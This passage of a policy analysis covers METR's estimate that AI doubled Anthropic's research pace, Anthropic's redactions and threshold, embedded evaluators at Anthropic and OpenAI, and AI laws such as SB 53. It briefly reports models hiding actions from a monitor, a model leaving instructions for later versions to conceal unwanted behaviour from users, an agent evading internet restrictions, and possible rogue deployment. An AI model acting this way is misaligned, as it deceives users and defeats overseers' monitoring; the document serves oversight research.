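METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This use of them is reasonable, because they would have counted against the conclusion if staff had reported little benefit. But the interviews and surveys cannot distinguish a doubling from a smaller or larger increase, so the estimate of a roughly twofold increase depends much more on AECI and on evidence that METR could not publish.

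### Whether progress will keep accelerating

METR saw no evidence that a lack of data, computing power or algorithmic improvements would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This surprised some readers, because researchers often expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last. METR had thought a large acceleration would probably require a notable increase in some other input to research. It concluded that there was a significant risk of progress accelerating further.

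METR was not confident that there were no bottlenecks. Its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it thought it might still be missing something important. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, who had extrapolated Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of research and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

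These forecasts deserve less weight than METR's estimate of the current pace. Todd's forecast relies on Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which is an uncertain guide to how close full automation is. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR, also took its assessment to mean that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But progress can become hard to oversee even without full automation. If the pace doubled again, evaluators would have half as long to study each improvement before the next one.

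### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the same right to redact it as in METR's review of the August risk report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk.

| Subject | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's access | A summary of the types of data | The detailed description |
| Causes of the acceleration | AI's estimated share, and that training compute was not the cause | Exactly what was driving it |
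| Bottlenecks | That METR saw no significant ones | The analysis supporting this |

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said this table and its other explanations covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had told it to remove. A reader may therefore know that an important piece of evidence exists but not whether it concerns, for instance, a new algorithm or a forecast for the next model.

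METR acknowledged that, because of this, the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Even to those who had seen the evidence, much of it had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate, so a second opinion would be useful even if METR had been careful.

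Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true of METR's overall conclusion, since it found the redacted evidence especially informative. But METR's remarks about multiple interpretations suggest that an unredacted report would not have removed all doubt. It might have persuaded some readers that the acceleration was real while giving others new reasons to question its size.

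Sam McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If competitors used that information to speed up their own research, publishing it would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

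This is a good reason to withhold a description of a new training method, but a less convincing one for withholding information about how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to KSL, Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of those details could help a competitor, for example if they showed that most gains came from one part of training. But an overall estimate with a fuller account of its uncertainty would reveal much less.

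McCandlish's argument also applies mainly to publication. Anthropic would not give its competitors a roadmap by showing the full report to a government body that had to keep it confidential. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted the ones made if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, an idea he credited to Kelsey Piper.

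### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In its review of the August risk report, METR said it was plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. METR also found that the public version of the report, which put the speed-up at less than twofold, "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, writing that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, was not surprised. METR's estimates support her reading, since they roughly fit the threshold's requirement of a doubling due in substantial part to AI.

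The policy's detailed conditions make the answer less certain. One of them compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If METR was right that the pace had doubled and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic's models in the earlier example would be gaining 20 points a year, compared with 12 without AI. That is about 1.7 times as fast, short of the doubling this condition requires. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to meet the condition, which is above METR's central estimate but within the range METR would not find surprising.

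This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025, which is probably wrong. If AI was already responsible for 2 of the original 10 points a year, the rate without AI would now be 10 points, and the condition would be met exactly. A small change in AI's assumed earlier contribution can therefore change the answer, even if everyone accepts METR's figures.

Another condition requires the current pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic had observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. METR instead compared the current pace with an average rate over a particular period. If Anthropic had progressed faster than that average during three earlier generations, meeting the condition would require more than double the average. Using AECI is also a problem because it focuses on tasks that are easy to grade, while the policy refers to aggregate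 capabilities. Cotra's reading was reasonable, but METR's published figures did not prove it.

The policy also lets Anthropic count progress that it expects but has not yet observed. Three new models had finished training in about four months, and METR thought progress could accelerate further, so even someone who doubted that the July models had crossed the threshold could think that Anthropic should declare the threshold met.

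In his response on 5 November, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not give Anthropic's position on the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis of its progress and where it stood under the policy. Five days later, in the amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic said the threshold had been met.

By then Anthropic and Cotra agreed that the company had met the threshold, but the filing did not establish when. If Anthropic met it only because of models it expected to build, its public statement in August could still have been correct. If the July models had already met it, as METR thought plausible, Anthropic was almost four months late to recognise this. To settle the question, the company would need to publish the date it considered the threshold met, the earlier period it used for comparison and its estimate of what progress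 would have been without AI.

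## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has since given this access to six METR staff, while OpenAI has signed narrower agreements with four organisations. Only METR's team at Anthropic clearly has enough access to check a company's progress measures and threshold decisions as well as its models.

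### The pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that companies first bring in embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate with one another, and that governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access" and would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

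Amodei considered embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any agreement to slow down. If two companies agree to limit how fast they develop AI, each will want to know whether the other is complying, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that embedded evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

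Sam Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea the same day and said that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The phrase "employee-like access" leaves room for disagreement, because a safety researcher and a salesperson at the same company have access to very different information.

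### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal tools on a par with that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. This should make it easier for METR to follow up a suspicion, because embedded evaluators can look up an answer or ask an employee in person. For its review of the February risk report, METR had relied partly on Anthropic's written answers to more than two dozen questions.

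The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

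The architecture exclusion is the most limiting one for an evaluator studying the speed of progress. If a new design made Anthropic's models much better and METR wanted to know how much of the design came from Claude, METR might need Anthropic's permission to see the most important evidence.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two defined beforehand. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed. METR (2025) had already commented on redactions in its review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report, and found them justified on balance. The lack of a veto is a clearer improvement than the right to comment on redactions, because Anthropic had kept a veto over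 a separate outside review of its August risk report.

These terms followed a dispute over what reviewers could publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared that findings might leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

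The publication right will be more useful if the categories turn out to be narrow. Anthropic still considers information about computing power and training commercially sensitive, and it gave a similar reason for redacting METR's acceleration study. An embedded evaluator could therefore reach a firm conclusion about the company's progress and still be unable to publish the best evidence for it.

### SecureBio and Accenture

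METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar to the second tier |

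SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. After this review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluating the most advanced models are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, and SecureBio's position currently falls short of them. An approval requirement could let Anthropic block an unfavourable review. But Anthropic has announced that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter, so people would at least notice if no review appeared.

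Anthropic had announced its partnership with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This is a forecast of investment and does not show how many evaluators will work at Anthropic or what they will see. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

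Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, at least for now. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants governments or a pooled fund to pay eventually. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can also evaluate other developers.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a published letter that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum criteria: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

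Direct funding does not necessarily break these rules, because Anthropic could pay Accenture the same amount whatever Accenture found. The rule about other business is harder for Accenture to satisfy, because it makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. If a lot of that work involved Claude, a very critical evaluation could cost Accenture sales.

### OpenAI's pilot and first phase

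OpenAI had already tried a small embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The two researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI devices stayed on the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes several vulnerabilities the researchers found, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

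OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done this, so readers could not judge how much was missing.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Its post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, says that each would receive resources suited to its evaluation. These may include source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved during training, and conversations with the staff responsible. The table also draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

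| Assessor | Question or task | Material or method |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff |
| Goodfire | What do models' internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Its own platform for analysing model internals |
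| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour that its tests missed? How well do its monitors work? | Samples of the model's behaviour, saved versions from the run and records of suspected misalignment |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's alignment tests after pretraining miss? | OpenAI's own evaluations |

Apollo's pilot involves six people for four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. One specific reason to examine training is that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых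 аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Unlike the summer's evaluators, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after establishing the fact independently, perhaps from a gap in the logs, or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over testimony that may be hard to confirm any other way.

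METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and the agreed access. Its second project, on monitoring, was still a preliminary agreement when OpenAI announced it. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought the work looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. That suggests some independence, but Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is unusual for an evaluator, because OpenAI might still want to buy it.

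### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but argued that they did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-like access. He noticed that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The company could meet the accord's commitment to independent assessments without providing the access Altman had promised.

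Others agreed with him. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might deter employees with serious concerns from getting in touch.

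OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved, and there is a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

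| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Assigned questions about alignment and safeguards |
| Access | On a par with Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected resources for each assessment |
| Conversations with staff | Employees can share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff, in Apollo's case, with OpenAI involved before substantive talks with others |
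| Publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Apollo can publish, subject to redactions and the rule on employees' statements |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months, in Apollo's case |

Mowshowitz's claim seems right about the first phase. An assessor with deep access to one training run can see things most employees never do, but that access is not employee-like if the assessor cannot talk freely to colleagues or pursue a problem beyond an assigned question. OpenAI describes these assessments as initial and plans further embedded work, so it is too early to say that the company has abandoned the pledge.

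In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December, Mowshowitz extended the criticism to the other companies making such commitments, including Anthropic. He thought they were withholding full employee-like access partly to protect their intellectual property. The criticism is weaker for Anthropic because many of its own staff presumably cannot see customer data or every detail of a model's design either, and METR's team can look into the company's practices generally.

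### What each evaluator can check

METR's team at Anthropic is in the best position to check an internal progress measure. For example, it could test Claude's ratings in the R&D Automation Index by reviewing some of the work records with the people involved.

The same team could examine a threshold decision. To find out when Anthropic met its acceleration threshold, for instance, METR could ask staff when they first thought it had been met and what evidence they had, then compare their answers with what the company was publishing at the time. METR's right to publish on Anthropic's practices should cover its findings, although Anthropic might redact some of the evidence. SecureBio can examine part of the reasoning behind decisions about biological and chemical risk, but not the company's progress measures. Accenture's announced work mainly concerns models and their safeguards.

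METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Apollo's covers several models and how OpenAI uses them internally, and Transluce studies the tests. None of these assignments covers the automated research intern, the perplexity data or whether any model has reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Their findings could still affect a threshold decision indirectly. If Apollo found that a model could sabotage its developers without alerting the monitors, OpenAI would have a weaker case for relying on those monitors to make a High or Critical model safe to release, even if it had not asked Apollo to review the decision.

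### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. None of the three appears to have announced an embedded team like METR's at Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta have taken part in METR's pilot risk assessments. xAI has given METR access and tokens for evaluations, which help with testing models but do not let anyone observe how the company makes decisions.

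The closest precedent is the *Frontier Risk Report* that METR published on 19 May, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* called it the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours also reported that models at all four companies had what they needed to start a minimal rogue deployment, though METR had said only that this was plausible.

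Because METR studied four companies over the same period, it could show that the problem extended beyond one careless developer. A team embedded at a single company cannot easily make that comparison, especially if it has to keep its work from colleagues who study competitors. The pilot's weakness was that it covered only February and March, and companies change their models and monitoring systems within months. Embedded teams could keep up with those changes, while occasional studies across several companies could show whether one company's results were unusual.

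### How far the bank comparison holds

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous decisions early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. But John Strand, who owns a security company, called the arrangement exactly the sort of oversight people had been asking for.

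Anthropic's figures on its AI agents support Krell's point. Its automated review flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or almost 17,000 for each of the six people on METR's team. If the evaluators read a random sample of 300 and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident only that serious problems affected no more than about 1% of the flagged transcripts, or 1,000 a week. The team can therefore detect common problems and check particular claims, but it could easily miss a rare incident that the automated systems had not ranked highly.

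A second difference is that regulators decide which examiners to send to a bank and can order it to change its practices, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who can criticise them but cannot order them to do anything. METR can tell the public what it finds, while bank examiners usually report in confidence. That is a significant advantage, but METR has it only while the company gives it access.

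METR uses its own funding, so money is less of a threat to its independence than to Accenture's. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it overlooks could be missed at both companies. Using more evaluators would reduce this risk, but it would also give more people access to trade secrets that they could take to a rival.

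On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals for risk assessments. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits on an evaluator's access. METR later said that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope and limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

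Anthropic's terms on redactions fit the proposal well. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also lets Apollo explain the effects of redactions, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to unapproved staff, which is hard to reconcile with private interviews. Timely publication will be difficult at both companies. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report took more than two months, and Apollo's pilot will last four months. By then, the models Apollo studied may no longer be the most capable in use.

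None of METR's proposals can force a company to admit evaluators or let them stay. Amodei therefore included embedded evaluators among his principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026). A legal requirement could stop a company from ending the arrangement after an embarrassing report, but lawmakers would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators and what happens when a company ignores them.

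## What laws and regulators can check

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks. The EU can demand evidence from developers directly, and US securities law covers what a company tells investors when it sells shares. None of these laws specifically regulates internal progress measures. A measure matters legally only when a company includes it in its framework or makes claims about it to regulators, the public or investors.

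| | Must the company follow its own framework? | Does it cover internal deployment or progress measures? | Who can demand evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Internal deployment, and progress measures that are part of a framework | The state's Attorney General, mainly by suing |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories to the code need a framework that meets its criteria | Partly | The European Commission |
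| White House accord | No | Only if companies choose to include them | Nobody |
| US securities law | No | Anything important to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who sue |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

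The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

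A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. But the law itself sets no thresholds, and a company could meet the outside assessment requirement by describing a very limited role for outsiders.

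Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule prohibits them from keeping changes secret but still lets them weaken their commitments. Anthropic explained its reasons when it made its pledge to pause conditional on its competitors, so the rule would not have prevented that change.

SB 53 is stricter about timing. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and can do so in a system card. For models it covers, the law now prohibits a delay like Google's in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

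### Internal models and incidents

The publication rule covers only models that a company deploys, which means making them available to a third party for use. Anthropic therefore did not need to publish such a summary for Model 2, which it had no plans to release. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office.

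The office must keep these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. State officials may learn about a dangerous internal model before the public does. However, the act does not direct the office to check the summaries or give it a specific power to demand the test data behind them.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

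Deciding whether an incident must be reported can require considerable judgement. The OpenAI agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September evaded a control during a training run, but it is debatable whether it deceived OpenAI or showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. OpenAI would initially decide whether it had to report the incident. From 2027, the office will give the legislature and governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

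### What California could prove

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

It would probably be hard to prove that Anthropic's August risk report violated this rule. The public version put the research speed-up below twofold and left out Anthropic's private view that it might be higher. A regulator could ask whether that omission misled readers. Anthropic could reply that the public version gave its best estimate, which would help it claim the good-faith exception. The regulator would also have to connect the statement to catastrophic risk or its management, since faster research is not itself a catastrophic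 risk under the act.

The act does make it easier to compare the public and private versions of a developer's documents. If a developer redacts a document it publishes to comply with the act, it must keep the full text for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law.

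Employees could be the best source of evidence. If staff who handle critical safety risks have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the act, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. A researcher who knows that a progress figure is misleading may not have a role that these protections cover, but California's general whistleblower law still applies.

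Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading AI companies. A lawsuit might still worry them more than the fine, because it could force them to hand over internal documents.

It may also be unclear which document the law requires a company to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic relies on the separate document to comply with SB 53, breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law. For example, to argue that Anthropic was legally required to publish a risk discussion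 for Mythos Preview, a critic would first need to show that the legally binding framework required one. A false public statement about following the Responsible Scaling Policy could still be illegal if it concerned the company's management of catastrophic risk.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, critics alleged that OpenAI had violated its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment if the company deploys models at that level internally on a large scale.

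The clause can be read in at least two ways. On the broad reading, every model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards once the company uses it widely. On the narrow reading, a model needs them only if it can also cause severe harm without a person directing it.

The broad reading fits the framework better. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework lists several things that safeguards against misalignment might establish, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI has to demonstrate a model's lack of autonomy as part of its safety argument and cannot use it as a reason to skip the argument.

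OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so it could argue that the requirement covers only models that have actually reached High, and that it had not established that GPT-5.3-Codex had. Punishing a company for a cautious label might discourage such labels. But if the label carried no obligations, a company could get credit for caution without providing the protections the public would expect.

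The allegation does not establish a violation. Only a civil action by the Attorney General could lead to a penalty. Stelling and colleagues considered it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. OpenAI could have prevented much of this dispute by stating in its framework whether a precautionary designation triggers the same duties as a confirmed one.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

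New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act uses SB 53's figures of 50 people or $1 billion. The paper describes both laws as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. This slightly overstates SB 53, which requires a company to describe its approach to mitigation and follow it, but doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

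Illinois's SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028. California's SB 53 does not, so the state depends mainly on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers. How much an audit adds will depend on its scope. An auditor might check only that a company held the required meetings and wrote the required reports, or might also examine whether the company's conclusions were right.

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management, so a company cannot reduce its obligations by promising less, as it can under SB 53.

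The European Commission also has stronger powers to obtain evidence. It can require a provider to hand over documents and other information, and can evaluate the model if these are not enough. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission made information requests that month.

The EU's powers over purely internal models are less certain, because the act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. A regulator could more easily ask about a progress measure if the company had used it to assess the risks of a model on the market, though the public might not see the answer. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to tell whether the code and similar new frameworks would achieve their safety goals.

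### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed in September 2026, is voluntary and includes a commitment to independent assessments. OpenAI linked its agreements with four outside assessors in November to the accord. This is some evidence that OpenAI is carrying out the commitment, although it chose the assessors and their tasks.

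Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

California law could give parts of the accord legal force. If a large developer wrote the commitment to independent assessments into the framework it publishes under SB 53, it would be legally required to keep that commitment. The developer could later remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and give a reason.

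### How vague frameworks limit enforcement

A duty to follow a framework requires only what the framework requires. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

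Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing provision for every criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
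| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The overall ceiling is three times the median, which suggests that companies could make much firmer commitments without inventing new methods. Thresholds are harder, since even the best existing provisions score only 39%. No company scored above 10% on setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

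These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company could have excellent safeguards but a vague framework, or a detailed framework that it doesn't follow. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, for example, but a broader assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The benchmark also draws on SaferAI's earlier proposals, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3.0.

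The comparisons of wording are more useful for judging whether a regulator could enforce a framework. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework defined its machine learning acceleration threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Under the earlier wording, an outsider who learned that the rate of progress had doubled would have had a good argument that the company had reached its threshold. The later wording removed the figure and the dates that this argument depends on.

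xAI made a similar change when it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, including one about giving information to outsiders. Both companies made these revisions before SB 53 became law, so the revisions do not show that the law caused companies to weaken their promises. But SB 53 now gives them a reason to prefer such wording, because a company that says it "may" invite outside testers can decline to do so without violating its framework.

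Stelling and colleagues argue that flexible frameworks can still help companies learn how to manage new risks. That is reasonable, since a badly chosen threshold could make a company focus on the wrong problem. But a regulator needs at least some fixed duties. It could easily check whether a company published reports on time, named a person responsible for each decision and obtained outside review when the rules required it, even while the science behind the thresholds remained uncertain.

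### A common threshold for AI research

Anterola and colleagues tried to write thresholds that would apply to several companies and that an outside auditor could check. They intended these as minimum standards, so companies could adopt stricter ones. For AI research, they proposed a threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

An auditor would measure a company's progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The auditor would calculate the gain in score per year between the company's latest frontier model and one from at least three months before, then divide it by the company's earlier rate of gain.

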